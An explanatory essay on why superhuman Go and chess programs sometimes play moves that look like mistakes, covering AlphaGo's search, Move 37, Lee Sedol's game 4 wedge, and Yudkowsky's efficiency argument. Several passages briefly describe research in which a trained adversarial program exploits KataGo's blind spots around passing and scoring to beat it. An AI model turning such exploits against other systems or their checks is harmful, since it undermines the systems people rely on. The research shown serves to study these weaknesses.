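# When a superhuman game program plays a move that looks like a mistake: skill humans lack or hidden error

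## How game programs choose a move and what counts as a mistake

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and Go programs since 2016. Both still occasionally play moves that strong human players take for blunders. Some of these moves are strong, some are blunders, and some serve an aim that the human observer did not have in mind. Observers have trouble telling these cases apart because they are weaker players than the programs.

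An *apparent mistake* is a move that a strong human judge, looking at the position, considers bad. A *real mistake* is one that worsens the result the player could have had with best play from both sides.

### The rules of Go, briefly

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black starts, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain *captures* it and removes all its stones from the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the usual computer scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround; the surrounded area is their *territory*. White also receives *komi*, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving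 second, and the half point rules out a draw. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called *handicap stones*.

At the end of a Go game, human players agree which stones are dead (certain to be captured whatever their owner does) and remove them before counting. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that every rule set the program KataGo supports scores the board automatically, without this agreement. Under such rules, a player who passes too early can lose a game that any human opponent would have conceded.

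### Two networks and a search

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui, and later programs have kept the outline of its design. Nobody can calculate Go to the end, because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play. A program therefore has to consider fewer moves in each position and stop looking ahead before the game is over. AlphaGo has one neural network for each of these tasks.

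The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS server, so it in effect predicts what a strong human would play. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time. DeepMind then trained a second version by having the network play against earlier copies of itself. This version won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the original. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, while the self-trained version concentrates on its single best move.

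The *value network* takes a position and returns a number estimating who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A 10% chance of winning is −0.8 on this scale, and a difference of 0.1 is five percentage points. The network was trained to predict only the result of the game, not the margin of victory, which leads to some odd-looking moves.

When DeepMind trained the network on whole human games, it memorised the outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This fixed the memorisation, which the developers could detect because they had new games to test on. But an average over test positions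 can still hide a type of position on which the network is badly wrong.

*Tree search* puts the two networks to work. AlphaGo repeats the following loop for as long as its time allows:

1. Starting from the position on the board, walk down the tree of continuations examined so far. At each step, take the move with the highest selection score (given below). On the opponent's turns, the score is reckoned from the opponent's side.
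2. At the edge of the tree, evaluate the position reached. AlphaGo averages two figures: the value network's estimate, and the result of one very fast, rather crude play-out to the end of the game. KataGo, an open-source program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, relies on its network alone.
3. Carry the result back up the path. Every move on it gains one *visit* and an updated average value.

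When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because a high average over a few visits may be a fluke.

Search makes the program much stronger. In DeepMind's internal tournament, at five seconds per move, the policy network playing alone had an Elo rating of 1517, while the full program on a single machine had 2890. (A gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins about 79% of games.) Newer networks depend less on search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a weak professional.

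### The selection rule

The score that steers the walk down the tree is

**Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)**

where

- Q is the average value of the positions examined so far below this move,
- P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move,
- N is the number of visits that all the moves in this position have received together,
- n is the number of visits that this move has received,
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

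Q steers the search towards moves that have done well. The rest is a bonus for moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. This bonus rises with P and with the total effort N, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. In the parameter table for the Fan Hui match, c is 5. Wu uses 1.1 for KataGo.

Programmers tune this formula by what wins games, and nobody derived it from first principles. In *PUCT formula*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, Sheppard (2018) confirmed that the papers on AlphaGo and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all give the same version, which differs from the formula in the work they cite. In the same thread, the researcher Martin Müller wrote that he had never read a principled argument for one way of shrinking the bonus over another.

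### How the search reaches a one-in-ten-thousand move

Suppose AlphaGo has spent N = 100,000 visits on a position. Its favourite move has P = 0.5 and has received 60,000 of them. Some other move has P = 0.0001, one in ten thousand, and has received none. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the two bonuses are:

- untried move: 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1 ≈ 0.16
- favourite: 5 × 0.5 × 316 / 60,001 ≈ 0.013

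The untried move's bonus is larger by about 0.145, or some seven percentage points of winning chances. The move has no average value yet, so the program gives it a provisional Q. If this is less than 0.145 below the favourite's Q, the untried move outscores the favourite and gets the next visit, unless a third move scores higher still. With a million visits in the same proportions, the untried move's bonus would be 0.5 and the favourite's 0.004, a lead of about 25 percentage points. While a move goes unvisited, its bonus keeps growing with √N, so the program will try every legal move if the search runs long enough.

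The strange move's bonus halves to 0.08 after the first visit, falls to about the favourite's 0.013 after ten, and is practically nothing after a thousand. From then on, the search keeps visiting the move only if its average value, Q, stays ahead of the favourite's by about 0.013, which is less than one percentage point. If it does, visits accumulate, but the move still needs more than 60,000 of them before AlphaGo will play it. It helps that AlphaGo extends its search when the most visited move and the highest valued move differ.

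So the policy network controls how soon the search first tries a move, and the evaluations determine what happens to the move after that. If the strange move has the same provisional Q as the favourite, c and N cancel out of the comparison, and the strange move gets its first visit only after the favourite has had about 5,000. A shorter search would miss it altogether. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post about the most famous of AlphaGo's surprising moves against Lee Sedol, raises this possibility, and the arithmetic supports it.

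The P in the example is the policy network's probability after AlphaGo rescales it for use in the formula. The value c = 5 comes from the version that played Fan Hui. DeepMind may have changed it for the match with Lee, which took place after the paper appeared.

The constants strongly affect which moves get searched. KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value equal to the average for the whole position, minus a deduction that approaches 0.2 as the search covers the moves its policy network favours. With c = 1.1, the bonus for our one-in-ten-thousand move after 100,000 visits is only 0.035, far too little to offset the deduction. By the same arithmetic, KataGo would not try the move until after more than three million visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. In ordinary use, then, KataGo will never examine such a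 move in the position on the board.

P means something different in AlphaGo and KataGo. In the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a low P means that humans rarely play the move. KataGo learned from its own games, starting from random play, so a low P means only that its network rates the move poorly. KataGo therefore need not play fewer surprising moves than AlphaGo, since a move that surprises a professional may be its first choice before any search begins.

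A program can learn to play a strange move only if the move turns up in training, and Wu describes how KataGo makes this more likely. KataGo runs a full search on about one turn in four of its training games. In these searches, a quarter of each candidate move's probability comes from random noise, which occasionally raises an unlikely move to several percent. Informal tests showed that noise alone was not enough, because even a good move it raised might get a poor first evaluation, and the search would then never return to it. KataGo therefore gives such a move at least √(2·P·N) visits once the search has tried it, where P is the move's probability with the noise included and N is the total number of visits. A move raised to 5% in a search of 1,000 visits gets at least ten. Afterwards KataGo removes the forced visits from the training record unless the search has found the move to be good.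 Otherwise the policy network would learn to imitate the noise, and noise moves are bad "the vast majority of the time".

The only reason to trust a program's odd move more than a random one is that it held up under search, either in this game or in the training games before it.

### Mistake by what standard?

The word "mistake" can refer to at least three standards, and people who argue about a program's move often use different ones.

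Working backwards from finished games, where the score gives the result, shows who wins each position under perfect play. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws, so every position is either won or lost, and a real mistake is a move that turns a won position into a lost one.

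This standard differs from the everyday meaning of "mistake". A move that gives up twenty points but keeps the win is not a mistake. A player in a lost position can't make one either, because the result can't get worse, so the standard doesn't help that player choose a move. AlphaGo, playing White, gave the program Crazy Stone four handicap stones and still won 77% of the games. White's position at the start of such a game is almost certainly lost against perfect play, in which case none of AlphaGo's opening moves could have been a mistake by this standard.

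A mistake can also be defined as a move that lowers the player's chances against a particular opponent. This standard can conflict with that of perfect play, because a trap that a perfect opponent would punish may be the best try against a careless one. Wang and colleagues trained a program whose strange play beats KataGo in most games but loses to human amateurs. Its games are full of errors by the standard of perfect play, yet its moves work against KataGo.

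**An expert's expectation** is the standard behind the term "apparent mistake". An expert may be surprised because the move is bad or because the idea is new to them, so this standard depends on the expert as much as the move. Surprise alone is common even with strong human play: AlphaGo's policy network, a good forecaster of human moves, ranked the move played first in 57.0% of the test positions and missed it in the other 43%. A surprising move is an apparent mistake only if the expert also thinks it is bad.

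The last two of these standards can be measured in an unsolved game. Researchers can test how a move fares against a given opponent by playing many games from the position after it and many from the position after the alternative, then comparing the number of wins. They can find out what experts expect by asking them or by using a network trained on their games.

Programs can't work out perfect play for most of a game of Go, because Go has approximately 10^172 possible positions. In chess, *tablebases* list the exact result of every position with few pieces. Late in a game of Go, too, so little may be undecided that people can work out the best move. Wang and colleagues show a position in which everything is settled apart from a *seki*, a local standoff where whoever plays first loses stones. Black is ahead and should pass. KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. A version that the researchers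 had stopped from passing early, to defend against an earlier trick, plays into the standoff, which is clearly a real mistake, and loses by 25.5 points.

For the long middle of the game, the usual substitute is the program's own *win probability*, which is easy to misread. AlphaGo's value network learned from games in which the program's self-trained policy played both sides. According to Silver and colleagues, the network's output approximates the result of such self-play, which in turn approximates the result of perfect play. Training directly improves the first approximation, and the developers can check it against new games, but they can only hope that the second holds. A position with a 60% win probability for one side is either won or lost under perfect play, and the 60% estimates how often that side would win if players like AlphaGo continued from there. If such players share a misunderstanding,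 it affects both sides of the training games and therefore the estimate.

More search improves the estimate, and in theory the values converge on those of perfect play as the number of visits goes to infinity. But no finite number of visits guarantees that they have converged. So when a stronger program evaluates a move differently from a weaker one, its evaluation is good evidence, and may be the best available, but it still measures how well the move works for a particular player.

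### Good or bad, explicable or opaque

An *opaque move* is one that no human can explain. Both opaque and explainable moves can be good or bad, which gives four possibilities.

| | A human can give the reason | No human can give the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Good move** | A capture that saves a surrounded group | A quiet move that pays off fifty moves later, through fights that nobody had read out |
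| **Bad move** | The move into the seki by the version of KataGo that could not pass | A move whose high value rests on an error in the network that nobody has traced |

Which column a move belongs in depends on who judges it and when, so a move can shift from the right-hand column to the left within an afternoon even though its quality hasn't changed. In one of Fan Hui's informal games, AlphaGo's search had predicted his reply to one of its moves. He played something else, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted.

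The bottom right cell covers two different cases. In the first, people can see that a move is bad because they have a *refutation*, a line of play that punishes it, but they can't explain why the program chose it. In the second, which is the hidden error that a sceptic has in mind, people have neither a refutation nor an explanation. They can't distinguish such a move from one in the cell above except by the result, and only if the opponent is strong enough to exploit the error.

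"Alien competence" and "opaque reasoning" can therefore both describe the same strange move. *Alien competence* is skill that produces good moves through considerations no human expert uses, so crediting a program with it implies that the move is good. Calling the reasoning opaque means only that humans cannot follow it. Both descriptions will often fit the good moves in the right-hand column, but reasoning can be opaque without showing alien competence. Someone who defends an odd move by saying that the program sees further than we do has assumed, without showing it, that the move comes from such skill.

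The search record doesn't show whether a surprising move is brilliant or a blunder. In either case, the program played the move because its average value held up during the search, so it received the most visits. A blunder can produce this record when the value network misjudges the position.

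## The case that strange moves show skill humans lack

The best-known strange move in Go is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Professional commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move is now a standard example of a program finding what experts could not. Stronger programs now exist, so we can check how good the move was.

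### The move

Lee had just placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to claim the area along that side. AlphaGo, playing Black, replied at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line further from the edge. This move, called a *shoulder hit*, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. The defender usually extends along the side and takes territory there, while the attacker gains *influence*, the effect that stones have on the open area around them.

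Shoulder hits are common against stones on the third line. A shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line gives the opponent more territory, because a row of stones on the third line encloses two points per stone and a row on the fourth encloses three. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote a saying among Go players that the third line gives territory and the fourth gives influence. By this reasoning, Black was inviting White to build along a line that offers influence and an extra point per stone. Baker and Fan remark, about a different AlphaGo game, that players tend to avoid exchanges that strengthen the opponent, since they are certain to lose something and may gain nothing in return.

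Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, watched the game live. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), he writes that P10 first struck him as a beginner's move because it let White secure the whole right side by playing Q10. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. He would have expected P7, which supports Black's stones in the lower right and prepares to contest White's claim from R8.

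Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind since losing to AlphaGo, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds, he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He told a reporter it was "not a human move" and kept calling it beautiful. His opinion deserves some weight because he had played against the program for five months, but ten seconds is too short to analyse a move whose effects take most of a game to appear.

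Lee left the room while his clock was running. He spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply, and then played P11 to defend the upper side instead of taking the territory at Q10. After the game he told reporters, as Motherboard quotes him, that at no moment had he thought AlphaGo's moves unreasonable. So P10 was an apparent mistake to the commentators but perhaps never to the opponent, who had thought about it for longest. (He was also speaking after a loss, when a player may be generous.)

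### What the one-in-ten-thousand figure measures

In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that a DeepMind programmer had found the number in AlphaGo's files. He said the move was at the edge of what the search considered, and that the search then moved it up to first choice.

This fits the program's design, since AlphaGo's policy network predicts what strong humans would play. But the figure is only that network's estimate, and its overall success at predicting human moves is weak evidence of its accuracy on moves this rare.

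The 1 in 10,000 figure for P10 does not measure how good the move was. With 36 stones on the board, Black had about 325 empty points to choose from, and strong players would never consider most of them. Many of those points must have had probabilities no higher than P10's, and nearly all of them would have been bad moves. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost.

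P10, the most famous "inhuman" move in Go, is among the first candidates in KataGo's search. A recent KataGo network, trained on KataGo's own games rather than human ones, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure.

### How later programs rate the move

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer review on a site for Go players, reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

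In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, a study of how to put the reasons for engine moves into words, Press and Golubev (2026) compare P10 with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, E12, G4 and D12. They followed each of the four moves for eight turns and found three properties that hold after P10 but not after the others. All three alternatives are on the left half of the board, away from Lee's stone, and Redmond's P7 is not among them. P7 isn't necessarily a bad move, but these rankings suggest that the commentators and KataGo disagreed about which part of the board mattered, as well as about how to play on the right.

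KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes at move 37 or over the next few moves. Black had other moves about as good as P10, and some KataGo users find it slightly worse than the best move. Lee's reply at P11 was also sound.

P10 was therefore close to the best move available, but there is little reason to think it was the only good one. KataGo's favorable evaluation is stronger evidence than AlphaGo's own, because KataGo learned independently. But the two programs share a general design, so they could make the same error.

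P10 doesn't start a fight that a player must calculate to the end, and a professional can easily see the likely replies and the shapes they produce. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Professionals had a rule of thumb for this, but it was too strict for this position. AlphaGo judged the position better, but a top professional can surprise strong amateurs in much the same way.

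Other games make a stronger case than move 37 does. Baker and Fan show one in which AlphaGo, playing Black, placed six stones along the second line, despite a saying they quote that playing there leads only to defeat. The stones earned Black 4 points of territory and gave White both strength and influence. AlphaGo had evaluated keeping White's stones apart as worth this loss, and it went on to reduce White's influence from above and below until it had a winning advantage. Baker and Fan say most players would have rejected the sequence at once. DeepMind chose this example to show the program at its best. But a later version of AlphaGo also won 60 out of 60 online games against professionals, and today's programs judge that many of those professionals were already in serious trouble by the end of the opening. Their opening judgment was worse than they knew, and commentators relied on the same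 judgment to decide which of AlphaGo's moves were mistakes.

### Whether the move decided the game

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 "proved to be decisive" because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

A good move can at most keep a won position won, so P10 could have decided the game only if the alternatives would have thrown away a win or if P10 led Lee to make mistakes he would not have made otherwise.

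KataGo rates other moves about as highly, which counts against the first possibility. Some evidence supports the second, since Lee used up a good part of his time on the reply. Regan notes that in the last quarter of the game Lee was down to one minute per move and seemed to stumble for lack of time, and for this reason he calls P10 a blow "in human terms". But a sufficiently baffling bad move might have taken Lee just as long to answer, so the time he lost is not evidence of skill.

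The course of the game doesn't fit Hassabis's account well either. Redmond thought that Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, and that AlphaGo built its advantage after Lee played a few slack moves. Regan cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move did not win the game. These are human opinions about a game that humans may have misread, and Regan himself asks who could check them besides AlphaGo. Lee said he never felt he was leading. But Hassabis himself said at the time, according to the American Go E-Journal, that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midway point, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. The game lasted 211 moves, so its midway point came almost 70 moves after move 37.

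The stone did prove useful near the end, when Black drove White back to the second line along the right side, from S10 down to S7, close to the stone. But many early stones turn out to be useful in a long game. Showing that this one was decisive would require comparing games that continue from P10 with games that continue from an alternative such as E12, and the evaluations suggest the difference would be small.

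DeepMind's reading from 2016 holds up better. In its account of the match, Google credits AlphaGo with looking at the whole board and finding solutions that humans "have been trained not to play or would not consider". "Trained not to play" describes well why professionals avoided P10. Even Hassabis does not call the move truly original invention, which he writes would mean creating a game as deep as Go rather than a new strategy within it.

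### Yudkowsky's efficiency argument

Experts who misjudged one good move cannot tell from that alone what to think about the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, offered a general answer in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), which he wrote after the second game and posted while AlphaGo was winning the third.

Yudkowsky starts from the view that AlphaGo was probably far stronger than Lee, even though the games looked close. Professionals thought the first two games had gone well for Lee at first and turned against him later. Yudkowsky suspects that Lee's chances had been shrinking steadily all along and that the professionals could not see it. He guesses that AlphaGo might have won even if Lee had received a one-stone handicap.

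Lantz reports in *go lives* that ten years later, in 2026, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two. Three games is a small sample, and the program was not AlphaGo, but the result suggests that the gap between programs and people is real and that the best humans can make it up with a small head start.

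The central idea of the argument is *efficiency relative to a judge*. Yudkowsky sets it out more fully on the reference site Arbital. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The definition has one part for beliefs and one for actions:

- *Epistemic efficiency*: you cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong.
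- *Instrumental efficiency*: the agent's strategy serves the agent's goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

For players to trust a game program's moves over their own, the program must be instrumentally efficient relative to them. AlphaGo's goal is to win, so it is instrumentally efficient relative to a professional if that professional can never think of a move with a better chance of winning than the one AlphaGo plays.

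Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market. Share prices are often wrong, and they sometimes move sharply when the error comes to light, but hardly anyone can predict which way. If your uncle claims he can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large companies a month ahead, you conclude that he is mistaken, however sensible his reasons sound. Yudkowsky thinks we should be just as suspicious of a professional Go player who claims to have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo.

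The comparison with markets is weakened by the lack of a similar way for observers to correct a game program. An investor who spots a wrong price can profit by trading on it, and the trade pushes the price towards the right value, so errors that people can see tend to disappear. A commentator who spots a bad move by AlphaGo has no such way to correct the program. Arbital similarly argues that outsiders may know for years that a company is making a mistake, which survives because they cannot profit by correcting it. AlphaGo's closest equivalent to a trader is the copy of itself that it plays in training, which punishes the errors it can find. Whether those include every error a human could find has to be tested, and evidence from the stock market cannot settle it. Arbital also concedes that markets have no parallel for instrumental efficiency, because prices do not choose between strategies.

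Yudkowsky explains why a good move can look bad even after an expert has seen it. He asks the reader to imagine an 11th-century inventor who wants to cool a house and has enough computing power to search an enormous number of designs, but only the knowledge of the time to judge them. The inventor might approve a design that evaporates water, by analogy with sweat, but would reject a diagram of an air conditioner because nobody then knew how pressure and heat are related. More computing power would not help, because the inventor lacks the knowledge to recognise the answer. Yudkowsky thinks professionals were in this position with some of AlphaGo's moves. They could study a move for as long as they liked and still not foresee its consequences.

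The story shows that looking stupid to an expert does not prove a design is bad. But the 11th-century inventor would be right to reject nearly every other arcane diagram in the pile. To pick out the one that works, the inventor must either have some other reason to trust its source, as Yudkowsky notes in passing, or build it and see whether the house gets cooler. For AlphaGo, that other reason is its record. Move 37 is also a milder case than the air conditioner, because Fan Hui thought he saw its point within seconds, and what the commentators lacked was an accurate sense of how good the position was.

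Yudkowsky concludes from this that if you think the best move is X and AlphaGo plays Y, you should infer that X was worse than you thought or that Y was better, not that AlphaGo made an inferior move.

### What the rule requires

The rule does not require the program to play perfectly. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo falls short of "God's Hand", the Go players' term for perfect play, but he claims that human professionals cannot detect where.

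Suppose a program makes 100 moves in contested positions, ten of which are real mistakes, and an expert objects to 20 of the 100. If the objections are unrelated to the mistakes, about two of the 20 will be right. The program errs quite often, but the expert would still do worse by overruling it. Now suppose the expert objects to eight of the ten mistakes. The expert is still wrong in 12 cases out of 20, but overruling the program could improve results if the eight mistakes are serious and the 12 needless corrections do little harm.

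The condition can be written with V for a move's true chance of winning. Over all the cases in which the judge prefers X and the program plays Y, the average of

**V(X) − V(Y)**

must not be above zero. The judge must also have no way of picking out a recognisable group of cases, such as one type of position, in which the average is above zero. If there is such a group, the judge should overrule the program there and defer to it elsewhere.

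A winning record supports this condition only indirectly. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. Likewise, he could expect the chess champion Garry Kasparov to win without knowing how. This reasoning is sound for predicting the outcome, but a driver who takes one wrong turn can still reach the airport, and a much stronger player can make a real mistake and still win. Inferring "this move is good" from "AlphaGo will win" requires the further claim that the judge cannot tell which moves are the exceptions.

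The answer also depends on who judges the move and what help they have. Yudkowsky's claims concern people who study the board unaided. AlphaGo may be efficient relative to them but not relative to a professional who consults a second program.

### The case of chess

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that partly withdrew what he had said about Go. He said the argument still applied to chess "without amendment", because chess programs had been far better than human players for years.

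Yudkowsky's evidence is a change in how people could explain the programs' moves. Early chess programs had habits that a strong player could describe. One played the centre badly, and an even earlier one moved its queen too much. Someone who knew of such a habit could predict a mistake. As the programs improved, these descriptions stopped being useful. Yudkowsky compares a modern program to a time machine that looks into the future and returns a move that will lead to a win. Real programs are weaker than that, and their moves differ from the time machine's. But a human master guessing the next move unaided can do no better than look for the winning move, so the master would make the same guess for both.

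If a master can name a kind of position in which the program will predictably fail to play the winning move, the program is not efficient relative to that master.

Arbital is more cautious about chess than the 2016 essay, which dismisses as laughable the idea that even the smartest human could spot a flaw in a chess program's play unaided. According to Arbital, chess programs are not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, and people do not dismiss a claimed improvement on a program's move as they would a claimed secret for beating the stock market. The page treats such a program as efficient relative to an ordinary person, meaning anyone other than "an International Grandmaster with hours to think about the game".

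Both statements imply that most people who think a chess program has blundered should assume the program is right. They differ about the strongest players with time to analyse, who are most likely to notice a real mistake. For those players, the fact that a program has lost obvious habits, such as moving the queen too often, is weak evidence that a strange move is sound, because a program can lose all the weaknesses that are easy to describe and keep others that appear only in rare positions.

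## The case that strange moves can be plain errors

AlphaGo had a weakness of this kind in 2016. Lee Sedol found it in game 4, three days after move 37, and won his only game of the match.

### Game 4

By 13 March AlphaGo led 3–0 and had already won the match. In game 4 it played Black and built up a large area of influence in the centre. Lee took territory elsewhere and waited until late to invade the centre. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, notes that Lee had tried this strategy since game 2 without success. It seemed to be failing again. A Go school's account, Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, puts AlphaGo's lead in the middle game at about ten points.

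Lee then played move 78 at L11, next to the middle of the board. The move was a *wedge*, a stone placed between two enemy stones to keep them apart. AlphaGo's policy network had given it about as low a probability as move 37. AlphaGo replied at K10 after about a minute, its usual time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a standard way to document learning systems, reports that experts considered AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 poor.

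People watching live were less sure. Techyes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) describes commentators wondering whether the baffling moves were mistakes or strategies that would work later, as other strange moves had that week.

While the game was still going on, Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 (WGBH, 2016). He said its value network put its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that this estimate fell only around move 87. AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85 while the estimate still made it the favourite.

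AlphaGo played more odd moves near the end. *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (British Go Association, 2016) describes these as strange moves that lost points, played when AlphaGo already estimated that it was behind. Smith (2016), in *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, attributes them to how AlphaGo judged positions, which was partly by playing them out quickly to the end. When nearly every play-out is a loss, the differences between moves are mostly noise, so the program chooses among them almost at random. These late moves made little difference to the result, because the moves from 79 to 87 had probably already lost the game. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning was below 20%.

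### What DeepMind said about the cause

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* attributes AlphaGo's error to its search, which had dismissed move 78, Lee's wedge, as irrelevant. That explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but not why it answered badly. Once Lee had played the wedge, the search started from a position that included it.

In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, started by Solomon, one contributor suggests how the surprise could still have mattered. A program like AlphaGo can keep the part of the search tree it has already examined, so it starts with plenty of analysis of a move it expected and almost none of a move it didn't. Another contributor replied that thinking longer at move 79 would probably not have helped, since AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for eight more moves. The second argument looks stronger, because if AlphaGo had only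 been short of analysis at move 79, its searches at moves 81, 83 and 85 should have begun to correct the estimate.

Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, discussed the error in a talk at Leiden that June. Players summarised it in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread that wineandgolover started in 2016. Huang's slide gave two possible causes, each with a question mark:

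- The *horizon effect*. The search stops before the bad consequence of a move appears, so the move looks fine. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an essay by a machine-learning specialist, likewise compares AlphaGo's weak moves with the horizon errors that chess programs used to make.
- A weak value network, because the training set contained too few similar positions.

The two causes are compatible, since stopping a search early does no harm if the network evaluates the final position well. Huang said the latest version answered move 78 correctly. According to the forum, DeepMind had mostly just trained the program longer.

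After the game, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS. But the team knew that the program had weaknesses. Silver has since said that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. It seemed to play far above any human unless it had a delusion, in which case it played far below. Based on that figure, he had predicted that AlphaGo would win the match 4–1.

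### Whether move 78 worked

Commentators called Lee's move brilliant, and Go players still call it divine. It probably does not work against best play.

Garlock reports that Redmond, who had praised the move during the game, was convinced by the next day that it did not work. Solomon's thread names a better reply at L10, next to the point AlphaGo chose. The reply was hard to find, and one professional who had followed the game said he had not seen it. Analysis by later programs supports Redmond's revised view. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78, and Go Magic says the same of modern engines in general.

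If they are right, Lee was losing both before and after he played the wedge, so the move was not a real mistake because he had no win to throw away. Solomon first suspected a bluff, then decided that the wedge was Lee's best path anyway and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. AlphaGo made the real mistake somewhere between moves 79 and 87, when it turned a won position into a lost one.

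Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* quotes Lee as saying he won the game "because luck was on my side".

### "Superhuman with bugs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay had told readers to assume that AlphaGo was right whenever they disagreed with it. After game 4, he instead thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid.

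He also gave the name *Kasparov Window* to the stage that AlphaGo seemed to have reached, in which a program is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand its weaknesses, exploit them and sometimes win. He had expected programs to pass through this window quickly, but now thought it might be wider. He had also taken the closeness of the earlier games as a sign that AlphaGo was winning in ways people couldn't see, and now he wondered whether it was only a result of how the search method worked.

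The revision takes away most of the practical value of his original rule, because an observer who sees a strange move can no longer assume it is good. The observer needs a way to tell the good moves from the few bad ones, and the essay doesn't supply one. Its claim that the strange moves are "mostly" good is also an impression from four games rather than a count.

Game 4 is weaker evidence against the narrower idea of efficiency relative to a judge than against the slogan. A program stops being efficient relative to a judge only if the judge can predict its errors, or at least detect them reliably. Lee thought he could. DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* reports that he believed AlphaGo had more trouble when it played Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. Game 5 could have tested the first of these weaknesses, but Lee asked to play Black himself to prove he could win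 with either colour.

### Game 5

This time AlphaGo won, after 280 moves, in spite of play that commentators and its own developers called a mistake.

In a fight early in the game, AlphaGo, playing White, could have rescued a group of stones and might have decided the game immediately, according to *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016), a commentary that DeepMind published in September 2016. Many live commentators had found the idea. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee replied at 59, and the group died.

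Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had not known a standard tactical trick. BuzzFeed News' *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human* quotes DeepMind calling this a "bad mistake" at the time. After the win, Hassabis still wrote of an "initial big mistake", Fortune (2016) reports. The same day's entry in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) is more cautious, saying that an early move looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move".

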